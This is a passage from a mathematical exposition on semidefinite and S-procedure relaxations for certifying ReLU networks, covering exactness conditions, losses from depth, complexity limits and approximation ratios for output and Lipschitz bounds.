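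$$\rho\ge|\hat y|\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho<\frac{\hat y}{1-\min\{0,\hat x/\hat y\}} .$$

A band of bad radii lies between these ranges. For $\hat y=1$ and a negative starting input $\hat x$, it runs from $1/(1+|\hat x|)$ to 1, so it widens as $\hat x$ moves away from zero.

For instance, let $\hat x=-3$, $\hat y=1$ and $\rho=\tfrac12$. The original problem is trivial here, since the allowed inputs are the numbers between ½ and 1½. The nearest to $\hat x$ is ½, at distance 3.5. The relaxation gives $\sqrt{11.25}\approx 3.35$ by averaging over the signals $(x,y)=(1.5,\,0.9)$ and $(-1.5,\,0.3)$ with equal weight. The average of $(x+3)^2$ is 11.25, the average of $(y-1)^2$ is exactly ¼, and the values of $y(x-y)$, 0.54 and −0.54, cancel.

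### One layer in Zhang's problem

For a layer $\max(0,Wx)$ with several neurons, Zhang divides the radius $\rho$ among the neurons and obtains one hyperboloid for each. Their intersection brings back several quadratic constraints, so he uses the lossy S-procedure and looks for conditions under which its multipliers still prove the right answer. This gives a sufficient condition, but not a necessary one. The relaxation is tight if the starting input already meets the target, or if

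$$\rho<\frac{\hat y_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|W\hat x-\hat y\|_\infty<\frac{\hat y_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}.$$

Here $\hat y_{\min}$ is the smallest target output and $\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, or the largest row sum of absolute values of a matrix. The number $\kappa$ is at least the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of $W$, so if that ratio is 10, the radius must be below $\hat y_{\min}/202$. The inverse exists only if the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs.

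These conditions cover only easy instances. If the starting input already meets the target, the answer is zero. In the other case, $\rho$ is smaller than every target output, so every neuron must be active. The constraint is then $\|Wx-\hat y\|\le\rho$, and the problem is convex without any relaxation. The theorem adds that the Shor relaxation also finds the answer, even though it does not specify in advance which neurons are active.

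Zhang's experiments suggest that exactness for one layer extends well beyond these conditions. He took the first layers of networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and solved 1,000 instances for each setting. Each instance started from one image and targeted the network's output on another. A solution counted as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the next. On a convolutional network, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, the success rate reached 100% for one layer and was 0% for two or more. On a network with layers of 50 neurons, one-layer failures were most common at intermediate radii, as the one-neuron theorem predicts.

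Zhang solved the convolutional instances with a rank-two method that can stop at a local optimum, so a failure does not by itself prove that no rank-one solution exists. But he reports that the method consistently succeeded when the relaxation was tight, so the 0% probably means that the relaxation was loose.

He also tested the relaxation on the usual attack problem, using a network with one hidden layer and increasing the radius $\rho$. The relaxation was tight for radii from 0.07 to 0.4 and from 60 upward, but loose in between. Even where it was loose, the input it produced fooled the classifier.

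### Many neurons on one ball

When the inputs form one ball, many neurons can be harmless. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, prove exactness for a ReLU layer on a ball centred at zero in which each neuron reads its own coordinate. For any weights $w_i$ and $g_i$ and with $y_i=\max(0,x_i)$,

$$\max_{\|x\|\le\rho}\ \sum_i(w_iy_i+g_ix_i)=\rho\,\|m\|,\qquad m_i=\max\{w_i+g_i,\,-g_i,\,0\}.$$

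Each coordinate can contribute at most $m_i|x_i|$, and the best way to divide the radius among the coordinates is in proportion to $m_i$. Chiu and colleagues derive the matching bound by duality. It can also be written as a single S-procedure identity. With $\tau=\|m\|/(2\rho)$ and $m\ne 0$,

$$\begin{aligned}\rho\|m\|-\sum_i(w_iy_i+g_ix_i)={}&\tau\big(\rho^2-\|x\|^2\big)+4\tau\sum_iy_i(x_i-y_i)\\&+\sum_i(m_i-w_i-g_i)\,y_i+\sum_i(m_i+g_i)(y_i-x_i)\\&+\tau\sum_i\Big(2y_i-x_i-\frac{\rho\, m_i}{\|m\|}\Big)^2 .\end{aligned}$$

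All the multipliers are nonnegative by the definition of $m_i$, and the last line is a sum of squares. The certificate uses only the ball and the three conditions for each neuron, and it is exact for any number of neurons.

Chiu and colleagues use this result to improve bound propagation, a family of fast methods that enclose each activation between linear functions and pass these back through the network. These methods usually work with intervals, so they replace the ball with the box around it, whose corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For the sum of $n$ ReLUs, the maximum is $\rho\sqrt n$ on the ball and $\rho n$ on the box. The new bound can improve on bound propagation by at most this factor of $\sqrt n$, which is an abstraction error that comes from describing a ball by intervals.

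The exactness depends on the centre. Move it to $(-3,\dots,-3)$, let the radius be 4, and bound the sum of the $n$ outputs again. If $k$ neurons are active, they have to share the radius, and the sum is at most $4\sqrt k-3k$. This is 1 for $k=1$ and negative for larger $k$, so the true maximum is 1 for every $n$. The S-procedure proves 4/3, also for every $n$:

$$\tfrac43-\sum_iy_i=\tfrac1{12}\Big(16-\sum_i(x_i+3)^2\Big)+\tfrac13\sum_iy_i(x_i-y_i)+\tfrac13\sum_i\Big(\tfrac32+\tfrac{x_i}2-y_i\Big)^2 .$$

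These constraints cannot reduce the loss further, because one neuron can still combine the signals $(-3,0)$ and $(3,3)$ while the others stay at $(-3,0)$. The loss stays at 1/3 on the ball because all the neurons share a single surplus, whereas it was $n/3$ on the box with the same centre, where each neuron had its own.

Exactness also depends on the directions of the neurons' weight vectors. Let three neurons compute $\max(0,w_i^\top x)$ on the unit disc, where $w_1,w_2,w_3$ are unit vectors 120° apart. The sum of the outputs is at most 1, but the certified bound is $3/(2\sqrt2)\approx 1.06$. The relaxation can spread $x$ evenly over all directions, which gives each $w_i^\top x$ a mean square of ½ and allows each neuron an average output of $1/(2\sqrt2)$. The disc is a ball centred at zero and the neurons have no biases, so this is another counterexample to the theorem of Azuma and colleagues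 on ball inputs.

### Why depth makes it harder

A second layer can cause loss even when it doesn't change the function the network computes. Zhang's example is $\max(0,\max(0,x))$, which equals $\max(0,x)$. The relaxation now has a vector for each of the two neurons. Projecting away the second neuron turns its target ball into a hyperboloid, so the first neuron's vector $\vec y$ has to satisfy a hyperbolic constraint instead of lying in a ball.

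For a given $\vec y$ at angle $\theta$ to $\vec e$ and a negative $\hat x$, the nearest $\vec x$ is at distance $\|\vec y\|+|\hat x|\cos\theta$ from the start. Tilting $\vec y$ away from $\vec e$ lowers the cosine. With a ball, the tilt also lengthens $\vec y$ quickly, so it usually doesn't reduce the total distance. The hyperbola curves the other way, so the same tilt lengthens $\vec y$ much less.

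With $\hat y=1$ and $\rho=\tfrac12$, the relaxation is tight for one layer when $\hat x>-1$, but loose for two layers when $\hat x<-\tfrac13$. At $\hat x=-\tfrac12$, the true distance is 1, while the two-layer relaxation gives $\sqrt6/2-\tfrac14\approx 0.975$. This is consistent with the rule that extra constraints never hurt, because the target constraint has also moved to a new variable and the first neuron's output no longer has to meet it directly.

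The effect accumulates. Apply the ReLU $k$ times to an input between −7 and 1, with only the interval constraint and the three conditions per neuron. The true maximum is 1 at any depth, but the certified bound rises:

| ReLUs in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bound | 1.33 | 2.04 | 2.60 | 3.11 | 3.53 | 4 |

Under the ReLU equation, each neuron's vector can turn by an angle $\alpha$ from the previous one if its length shrinks by the factor $\cos\alpha$. The first neuron's vector can be perpendicular to $\vec e$ with length 4, which represents an output of 0. Later neurons turn it toward $\vec e$ in small steps. With three or more layers, the bound is $4\cos^k(\pi/2k)$, which tends to 4 as $k$ grows because the vector loses almost no length over many small turns.

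Adding $y(1-y)\ge 0$ for the first neuron's output removes the entire loss, because it keeps that neuron's vector no longer than 1 and no later ReLU can lengthen it. Raghunathan and colleagues observed the same benefit on an adversarially trained MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. An attack succeeded on 9% of 1,000 test images. Their relaxation failed to certify 18% of the images with intervals at every layer, and more than 90% without the intermediate intervals.

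Balls are harder to propagate through layers than intervals. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that this enclosure can widen the set in its narrowest direction by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the suitably scaled weight matrix. They call this form of abstraction error geometric loss. They also describe a functional loss when the set is not centred at zero, which arises because SDP-CROWN takes the slopes of its linear bounds from a method designed for boxes.

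Their remedy keeps the tilted ellipsoid and optimizes the slopes. On one adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this raised the share of images certified from 9% to 39.5%. Attacks showed that at most 63.5% could be certified. Optimizing the slopes does not always restore exactness. In the example with centre −3 and radius 4, the best slope for this relaxation is zero, and the bound is still 4/3.

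A loose bound can still be enough to decide a classification. In Chiu and colleagues' SDP-CROWN experiments, a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53% of the images for a small MNIST network, and attacks showed that at most 54% could be certified. They had trained the network to respond weakly to input changes, which makes certification easier, but the result still shows that most certificates need much less than exactness.

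### The limit set by complexity

Unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can turn every ReLU network into a polynomial-size list of quadratic constraints that makes the S-procedure exact. With such a list, solving the resulting semidefinite program would decide whether the network's output can exceed a given number, which is an NP-hard problem. The argument holds even though semidefinite solvers return approximate values. For weights with few digits, the true maximum is a fraction with polynomially many digits, and solvers can reach the precision needed to recognize it in polynomial time under standard conditions on the size of the solutions.

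Suppose instead that good constraints always exist but are hard to find. If the constraints and multipliers too have polynomially many digits, and there are short proofs that the constraints are valid, then together they would form a short, easily checked proof that the output stays below its limit. Every problem in coNP would then have such proofs, so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect neither equality to hold.

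Chiu and colleagues conclude from NP-hardness that any convex relaxation must become loose for large enough perturbations. This is too broad, because the argument applies only to relaxations that can be solved efficiently. An exact convex formulation exists, but it uses copositive matrices, which are hard to recognize. The argument also doesn't cover relaxations with exponentially many constraints, or special networks such as a single layer on a centred ball.

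The network that Sälzer and Lange build from a logical formula shows the failure. Its output reaches $n/2$ exactly when some assignment of the $n$ variables satisfies the formula. If all $2^n$ inputs with entries 0 and 1 have equal weight, the neurons for the variables behave correctly, and the output of every clause neuron is set to 0, even where the clause fails, then the average output is $n/2$.

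These signals satisfy every neuron-wise constraint on average. The input of a clause neuron is 1 minus the number of conditions that hold. For a clause with three different variables, this input has mean −½ and mean square 1. A real ReLU whose input is −2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise has the same averages and always outputs 0. Every neuron-wise quadratic constraint therefore has the same average value in both cases, so the certified bound is $n/2$ whether or not the formula has a solution.

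With three variables and all eight possible clauses on them, every assignment violates exactly one clause. The network's largest output is ½, and the best bound from neuron-wise constraints is 3/2.

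## How large the loss can be: approximation ratios

For the network built from eight clauses, the best bound from neuron-wise constraints was 3/2, three times the true maximum of ½. For some families of problems, one limit on this factor holds for every member. An approximation ratio for such a family is a number α between 0 and 1 with

$$\text{abstract value}\ \ge\ \alpha\cdot\text{certified bound}$$

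for every problem in it. A ratio of 1 means that the S-procedure is lossless. Some papers give the inverse, 1/α, which is the largest factor by which the bound can overshoot.

When a certificate fails, an approximation ratio can sometimes show that the constraints allow a violation of the claim. Suppose the ratio α is 0.9 and we want to prove that an output is at most 1. If the best certified bound is 1.2, the abstract value is at least 1.08, so some signal satisfies the constraints and violates the claim. If there is no abstraction error, some real input also violates it. If the best certified bound is 1.05, the abstract value lies between 0.945 and 1.05, so the claim remains open.

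An approximation ratio depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to an output doesn't change the loss but brings the ratio closer to 1, and subtracting a constant can make the ratio as small as we like. Most of the theorems below avoid this problem by considering quadratic forms, which are zero at the origin.

### Three numbers between −1 and 1

Let $x_1,x_2,x_3$ lie between −1 and 1, and maximize

$$\tfrac14\big[(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_1-x_3)^2+(x_2-x_3)^2\big].$$

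The function is convex, so it has a maximum with every number at an end of its interval. At least two of the numbers are then equal, and the best choice puts the third at the opposite end. Two of the squares are 4 and the other is 0, so the maximum is 2. The S-procedure proves only 9/4:

$$\tfrac94-\tfrac14\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2=\tfrac34\sum_i(1-x_i^2)+\tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2 .$$

In the Shor relaxation, the three numbers become vectors of length at most 1. Three unit vectors in a plane can point 120° apart:

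$$\vec x_1=(1,0),\qquad \vec x_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\big),\qquad \vec x_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\big).$$

Each pair has squared distance 3, so the relaxation reaches $\tfrac14\cdot 9=\tfrac94$, and no multipliers can prove a smaller bound. The ratio is $2/\tfrac94=\tfrac89$. The loss occurs because three points in a plane can all be far from each other, but two of any three points on the interval are always close.

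### Rounding with a random hyperplane

This example is the smallest interesting case of the maximum cut problem. Given a graph whose edges have weights $w_{ij}$, we split the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. If $x_i=\pm1$ records the group of vertex $i$, the total weight between the groups is $\tfrac14\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2$. The three numbers above correspond to a triangle whose edges all have weight 1.

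Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, prove that the ratio is greater than 0.87856 for every graph with nonnegative weights. They turn the relaxation's vectors back into numbers by choosing a random hyperplane through the origin and setting $x_i=1$ for every vertex whose vector lies on one side and $x_i=-1$ for the others.

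Two unit vectors at an angle θ land on opposite sides with probability θ/π. The edge between them therefore contributes $w_{ij}\theta/\pi$ to the cut on average. In the relaxation it contributes a quarter of the squared distance, $w_{ij}(1-\cos\theta)/2$. The quotient

$$\frac{2\theta}{\pi(1-\cos\theta)}$$

is smallest at about 134°, where it is just above 0.87856. Since no weight is negative, we can add up this comparison over all edges. The average cut is at least 0.87856 times the relaxation's value, so some cut is at least that large. In the triangle, every line through the origin leaves two vectors on one side and one on the other (unless it runs along a vector), so the rounding always finds the true maximum of 2.

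The ratio does not depend on $n$, even though a graph with $n$ vertices has $n$ constraints. The rounded numbers are ±1, so they always satisfy $x_i^2\le 1$ and the only loss is in the objective. The guarantee is nearly the best possible for this relaxation, since a ring of five vertices has ratio 0.88445. In preliminary tests on several types of random graphs, Goemans and Williamson usually found cuts within a factor of 0.96 of the optimum.

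With negative weights, the comparison goes the wrong way for some edges. But if the objective's matrix $A$ is positive semidefinite, the maximum of $x^\top Ax$ over vectors $x$ with entries between −1 and 1 is at least $2/\pi\approx0.637$ times the relaxation's value. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) credits this theorem to Yurii Nesterov.

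The same random hyperplane proves it. Let $X$ be the optimal matrix. We may assume that its diagonal entries are 1, because raising them cannot lower the value when $A$ is positive semidefinite. From the probability θ/π, the average of $x_ix_j$ is

$$1-\frac{2\theta}\pi=\frac2\pi\arcsin X_{ij}.$$

The power series of the arcsine, $t+t^3/6+\dots$, has no negative coefficients. The entrywise product of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, so $\arcsin X-X$ is positive semidefinite, with the arcsine taken entrywise. The average of $x^\top Ax$ is therefore at least $\tfrac2\pi\langle A,X\rangle$.

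Efficient methods cannot avoid some loss, because approximating these maxima even to within about 5% is NP-hard (Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos, 2002, *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*).

### Where the number of constraints enters

Intervals around zero are a special case of ellipsoids centred at the origin. Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky (1999), in *On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center*, consider the problem

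$$\text{maximize } x^\top Ax\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^\top A_ix\le 1,\quad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where $A$ can be any symmetric matrix, every $A_i$ is positive semidefinite and their sum is positive definite. They prove that

$$\text{maximum}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{relaxation}}{2\ln(2m^2)} .$$

We can derive this bound with the random-sign argument from the discussion of the S-lemma. By the Barvinok–Pataki bound, the relaxation has an optimal $X$ of rank $r\le m$. We write $X=DD^\top$ with $D^\top AD$ diagonal and set $x=D\xi$, where $\xi$ is a vector of $r$ random signs. Then $x^\top Ax$ equals the relaxation's value $\langle A,X\rangle$ for every choice of $\xi$.

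The constraints hold only on average. For each $i$, we can write

$$x^\top A_ix=\sum_{k=1}^r(b_k^\top\xi)^2,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^r\|b_k\|^2=\langle A_i,X\rangle\le 1 .$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of random signs, $(b_k^\top\xi)^2$ exceeds $t\|b_k\|^2$ with probability at most $2e^{-t/2}$. If none of these squares is too large, then $x^\top A_ix\le t$. All the constraints together contain at most $mr\le m^2$ squares, so the probability that any of them is too large is at most

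$$2m^2e^{-t/2}.$$

This is below 1 whenever $t>2\ln(2m^2)$, so some choice of signs keeps every constraint value at most $t$. Dividing $x$ by $\sqrt t$ then makes every constraint hold and divides the objective by $t$. Letting $t$ approach $2\ln(2m^2)$ gives the theorem.

The number of constraints matters because the rounded point could violate any of them. The probability of violating a given constraint falls exponentially in $t$, so a modest increase in $t$ makes up for many more constraints. The overshoot is at most a factor of 10.6 for 10 constraints, 19.8 for 100 and 56.6 for a million. For a single constraint the formula gives 1.39, but the S-lemma guarantees 1, so the formula is not always tight.

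Nemirovski and colleagues show that the logarithm is necessary. For example, choose unit vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ in $n$ dimensions so that every direction is within 60° of at least one of them. This takes at most $3^n$ vectors. Now maximize $\|x\|^2$ subject to $(a_k^\top x)^2\le 1$ for all $k$. For every $x$, some $a_k$ satisfies $a_k^\top x\ge\tfrac12\|x\|$, so $\|x\|^2$ is at most 4 for any feasible $x$. But the identity matrix satisfies the relaxed constraints and gives the value $n$. The overshoot is therefore at least $n/4$, which is at least $0.22\ln m$ because $m\le 3^n$. In this construction, an overshoot of 25 needs 100 dimensions and up to $3^{100}$ constraints, about $5\cdot10^{47}$.

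### Measuring the loss in perturbation size

When we certify a classifier, the size of the perturbations that the certificate covers often matters more than the bound itself. Ben-Tal and colleagues measure the loss on this scale. They consider claims of the form

$$\|a+By\|^2\le c+2b^\top y\qquad\text{for every perturbation } y \text{ in a given set.}$$

A network whose neurons are all decided fits this form. The claim could be that the output vector stays within a certain distance of a target.

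Suppose the S-procedure fails to prove such a claim. By how much do we have to enlarge the set of perturbations before we can be sure that it contains a violation? Ben-Tal and colleagues call this factor the level of conservativeness. If the set is a box centred at zero, the factor is at most $\pi/2\approx1.57$ in any dimension. If it is the intersection of centred ellipsoids $y^\top Q_ky\le 1$, the factor is at most

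$$\sqrt{2\ln\Big(6\sum_k\operatorname{rank}Q_k\Big)} .$$

The box for a 28-by-28 image is an intersection of 784 ellipsoids of rank one, so the formula for ellipsoids applies and gives a factor of 4.1. The specialized result for boxes gives a factor of 1.57. If the S-procedure cannot certify changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, some change of at most 0.157 per pixel violates the claim. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that a factor of this size matters little in practice, because people can rarely specify the amount of uncertainty more precisely than that.

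The bound for ellipsoids comes from their approximate S-lemma, which Derinkuyu and Pınar restate for the problem

$$\text{maximize } y^\top Ry\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^\top R_0y\le r_0,\quad y^\top R_ky\le 1,\quad k=1,\dots,K .$$

Here $R$ and $R_0$ can be any symmetric matrices, $r_0$ is positive, $R_1,\dots,R_K$ are positive semidefinite, and some combination of $R_0,\dots,R_K$ with nonnegative weights is positive definite. The relaxation then overshoots the maximum by a factor of at most

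$$2\ln\Big(6\sum_k\operatorname{rank}R_k\Big)\quad\text{or}\quad 2\ln\Big(16n^2\sum_k\operatorname{rank}R_k\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of variables. The smaller factor applies if $R_0$ has the form $aa^\top$ for some vector $a$. There is also a point that reaches the relaxation's value and satisfies the constraint with $R_0$ exactly, and its values for the other constraints are at most this factor instead of 1.

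The constraint with $R_0$ lets the claim include linear terms. We multiply each linear term by an extra variable $t$ and require $t^2\le 1$, a constraint whose matrix has the form $aa^\top$. This works because the perturbation set contains $-y$ whenever it contains $y$, so if $(t,y)$ violates the enlarged claim, then $y$ or $-y$ violates the original one. Derinkuyu and Pınar correct a faulty step in Ben-Tal and colleagues' derivation of the level of conservativeness, but the bound stays the same.

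For boxes, Ben-Tal and colleagues rely on the matrix cube theorem of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. It is about keeping a matrix $B_0+\sum_ly_lB_l$ positive semidefinite for all numbers $y_l$ between −ε and ε. A sufficient condition is that there are matrices $X_l$ with

$$X_l\succeq \varepsilon B_l,\qquad X_l\succeq-\varepsilon B_l,\qquad \sum_lX_l\preceq B_0 ,$$

since every $y_lB_l$ is then at least $-X_l$. If no such matrices exist and every $B_l$ has rank at most 2, the matrix fails to be positive semidefinite for some $y_l$ between $-\tfrac\pi2\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac\pi2\varepsilon$. The Schur complement turns the quadratic claim above into a problem of this kind, with matrices of rank at most 2. The number of uncertain quantities again has no effect on the guarantee.

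### Does the loss grow with the number of constraints?

The logarithmic bound describes the worst case for each $m$, so adding constraints to a particular problem need not make the S-procedure more conservative. The $n$ separate neurons of the previous section have the ratio 3/4 for every $n$. On a box, a positive semidefinite objective has a ratio of at least 2/π however many intervals there are. Zhang distinguishes the general bounds of Goemans and Williamson, which cover whole classes of relaxations, from his own work, which identifies particular relaxations that are exact.

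The shape of the constraints can matter far more than their number. Take $m\ge2$ unit vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ in the plane, with an angle of $\pi/m$ between neighbours, and minimize $\|x\|^2$ subject to $(a_k^\top x)^2\ge 1$. These constraints require $x$ to lie outside strips instead of inside ellipsoids. Since

$$\|x\|^2-2=\frac2m\sum_{k=1}^m\big((a_k^\top x)^2-1\big),$$

the S-procedure proves a lower bound of 2. It cannot do better, because the identity matrix satisfies the relaxed constraints and has trace 2. The true minimum is $1/\sin^2(\pi/2m)$, which is 4 for three constraints, 41 for ten and about 4,053 for a hundred. The ratio of the bound to the minimum falls roughly as $1/m^2$, much faster than a logarithm. But the certified bound stays at 2 throughout. The added constraints push the true minimum up, and the S-procedure cannot make use of them.

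Even three constraints can have no ratio at all. Maximize $x^2$ subject to

$$x^2\le y^2+\delta,\qquad y^2\le 1,\qquad xy=0,$$

with a small positive δ. If $y$ is not zero, $x$ must be. If $y$ is zero, $x^2$ is at most δ, so the maximum is δ. The relaxation allows the average of the signals $(\sqrt{1+\delta},1)$ and $(\sqrt{1+\delta},-1)$, whose products $xy$ cancel, and its value is $1+\delta$. As δ shrinks, the ratio tends to 0. The ReLU equation $y(z-y)=0$ is also a product that has to be zero, so we should not expect a ratio for networks without further conditions.

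### Slopes of networks with one hidden layer

Wang and colleagues found such conditions by looking at slopes instead of outputs. They study networks with one hidden layer and one output,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^nu_i\,\phi(w_i^\top x+b_i).$$

The Lipschitz constant here is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Let $f$ be the right class's score minus a wrong class's score. If $f$ equals 3 at some image and its Lipschitz constant is at most 10, then no change to the image smaller than 0.3 can make the two scores equal.

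For ReLU neurons, the gradient of $f$ is $\sum_is_iu_iw_i$, where $s_i$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The biases decide which patterns of active neurons can occur. Wang and colleagues ignore this and allow all $2^n$ patterns, which gives the formal Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on the true one. If we measure input changes by their Euclidean length, the formal constant is

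$$\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big\|\sum_is_iu_iw_i\Big\| .$$

The theorem with the ratio 2/π applies once each $s_i$ is replaced with $\tfrac12(t_0+t_i)$, where $t_0$ and $t_i$ are ±1. If $t_0=-1$, reversing all the signs makes $t_0=1$ and leaves the length unchanged. The squared length is then a positive semidefinite quadratic form in $n+1$ signs. The relaxation's value is at most $\pi/2$ times the maximum of this form, so after taking the square root, the bound on the slope is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$ times the maximum length.

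If the size of a change is the largest change in any one input, the gradient's length has to be replaced by the sum of its absolute entries. We can write this sum with one more sign $x_j$ per input, and the formal constant becomes

$$\max\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}u_iw_{ij}\,x_j\,(t_0+t_i).$$

Every term is now a product of a sign from one group and a sign from another. By Grothendieck's inequality, replacing the signs with unit vectors increases the maximum by at most a fixed factor $K_G$, whose exact value is unknown but less than 1.783. A radius certified with the relaxation is therefore at least 56% of the radius that the formal constant would certify. For Euclidean length, it is at least 80%. Neither figure depends on the number of neurons or inputs.

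For Euclidean length, this relaxation is the dual of LipSDP, an earlier certification method based on the S-procedure. LipSDP applies the sector bound to differences. If an input change $\Delta x$ changes the neurons' outputs by $\Delta y_i$, it looks for multipliers $\lambda_i\ge 0$ with

$$\zeta\|\Delta x\|^2-\Big(\sum_iu_i\Delta y_i\Big)^2-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta y_i\,(w_i^\top\Delta x-\Delta y_i)\ \ge\ 0 ,$$

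which proves that the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt\zeta$. The biases cancel in the differences, so no linear terms remain.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a variant of LipSDP that constrains pairs of neurons can fail to give an upper bound. The pair constraints, from Fazlyab and colleagues, hold for the outputs of two neurons at the same input, but not for the changes in those outputs between two inputs. Suppose the inputs of two neurons both rise by 1 while one neuron is active and the other is inactive. The output changes are then 1 and 0. The constraint requires $(1-0)\big((1-1)-(1-0)\big)$ to be nonnegative, but it equals $-1$.

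The constants 1.253 and $K_G$ are probably the best that an efficient method can guarantee for formal Lipschitz constants. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that improving on either constant is NP-hard for the underlying matrix problems. The proof for $K_G$ relies on the unique games conjecture, a widely used assumption in complexity theory. They also cite work showing that some measures of input change that lie between Euclidean length and the sum of absolute changes allow no constant ratio.

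They tested the relaxations on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits:

| Hidden neurons | Largest single change: bound | Comparison value | Factor | Euclidean length: bound | Comparison value | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 134.76 | 1.06 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 185.18 | 175.24 | 1.06 | 8.801 | 8.799 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 287.60 | 253.89 | 1.13 | 12.573 | 11.901 | 1.06 |
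| 256 | 425.04 | 306.98 | 1.38 | 18.590 | 14.610 | 1.27 |

For 8 and 16 neurons, the comparison value is the exact formal constant, found by trying every pattern. For larger networks, it is the steepest slope at 200,000 sampled inputs, which may be well below the true constant. The factor of 1.27 in the last row is above the guaranteed maximum of 1.253. By the theorem, the formal constant of that network must be at least 14.83, so the sampled slope is below the formal constant and accounts for at least part of the gap. The rise in the factors from 16 to 256 neurons is therefore weak evidence that the relaxation itself gets worse with width.

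These guarantees limit the relaxation error but not the abstraction error. The network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$ always outputs 0, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. Its formal constant is 1 because it allows one neuron to be active while its identical copy is inactive. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that approximating the true constant of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard when we measure a change to the input by the largest change in any single coordinate.

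### From slopes to outputs

For some networks, the same guarantee covers the output itself. Let

$$f(x)=\sum_ic_i\max(0,w_i^\top x),\qquad c_i\ge 0,\qquad -1\le x_j\le 1 .$$

This network has one hidden layer, no biases, inputs centred at zero and nonnegative output weights. Since $\max(0,z)$ is the larger of $0\cdot z$ and $1\cdot z$, the largest output is

$$\max_x\ \max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_is_ic_iw_i^\top x ,$$

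which is exactly the formal Lipschitz constant for the largest single change.

The usual relaxation with the three ReLU conditions inherits the ratio. It turns the input of neuron $i$ into a vector $\vec z_i=\sum_jw_{ij}\vec x_j$, and the neuron contributes at most $\tfrac12c_i(\vec z_i\cdot\vec e+\|\vec z_i\|)$. The length $\|\vec z_i\|$ is the inner product of $\vec z_i$ with some unit vector $\vec s_i$. The relaxation's value is therefore at most

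$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}c_iw_{ij}\,\vec x_j\cdot(\vec e+\vec s_i),$$

which is the expression from Grothendieck's inequality with vectors in place of signs. The certified bound is less than 1.783 times the true maximum for any number of neurons. In the earlier example of two neurons that share their inputs, the bound was $1+\sqrt2$ and the maximum was 2, a factor of 1.21.

Each of the conditions on this network is necessary. Suppose the output weights may have both signs, as in $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$, and the input is 1 or −1 with equal weight. Suppose also that the first neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$ while its copy outputs 0 for both inputs. All three ReLU conditions hold on average for both neurons, so the relaxation allows an average output of ½, while the true output is always 0. The pair constraint helps here because it forces the two neurons' outputs to be equal.

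If the input interval is not centred at zero, there may be no fixed approximation ratio, even for a single neuron. Let $y=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ between −8 and a small positive number δ, so the maximum of $y$ is δ. With weight ¾ on the signal $(-4,0)$ and ¼ on the signal $(4,4)$, the average of $(x+8)(\delta-x)$ is $6\delta$, so the interval constraint holds on average, as do the ReLU conditions. The average output is 1, so for δ = 0.01 the certified bound is at least 100 times the true maximum. A bias has the same effect because it shifts the interval. As in the previous section, adding $y(\delta-y)\ge 0$ restores the exact bound.

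A bias at the output can make the ratio of the maximum to the bound arbitrarily small, and neuron-wise constraints cannot prevent this. In the example with shared inputs, the maximum is 2 and no such constraints lower the bound of $1+\sqrt2$. If we subtract $2-\delta$ from that network's output, the maximum becomes $\delta$ and the best bound from neuron-wise constraints becomes about $0.41+\delta$. The loss is unchanged, but the ratio approaches zero as $\delta$ does. The margins of a classifier behave the same way. A certificate has to show that a margin is below zero, and near zero the ratio is almost uninformative, so the absolute loss is a better measure there.

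Deep networks also lack the structure that the rounding arguments need. In the proof for ellipsoids, we shrank the rounded point until it satisfied every constraint, but shrinking cannot fix a ReLU equation that holds only on average. In a network with one hidden layer, we can round the inputs alone and then run the network to get correct neuron outputs. With more layers, the slope contains products of one sign for the input and one sign for each hidden layer. Wang and colleagues note that whether any efficient method approximates general problems of this kind within a constant factor is an open question.

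They extend their S-procedure bound to deep networks but leave open whether it has an approximation ratio independent of the network. With 64 neurons in each hidden layer, the bound was 1.7 times the steepest sampled slope for a three-layer network, 4.4 times for seven layers and 7.4 times for eight. These factors combine relaxation error, the bound's allowance for patterns of active neurons that never occur, and steep slopes that the sampling missed. The simplest alternative, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, gave a bound almost 10,000 times larger than the S-procedure's for the eight-layer network.

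## The exact formulation with copositive matrices

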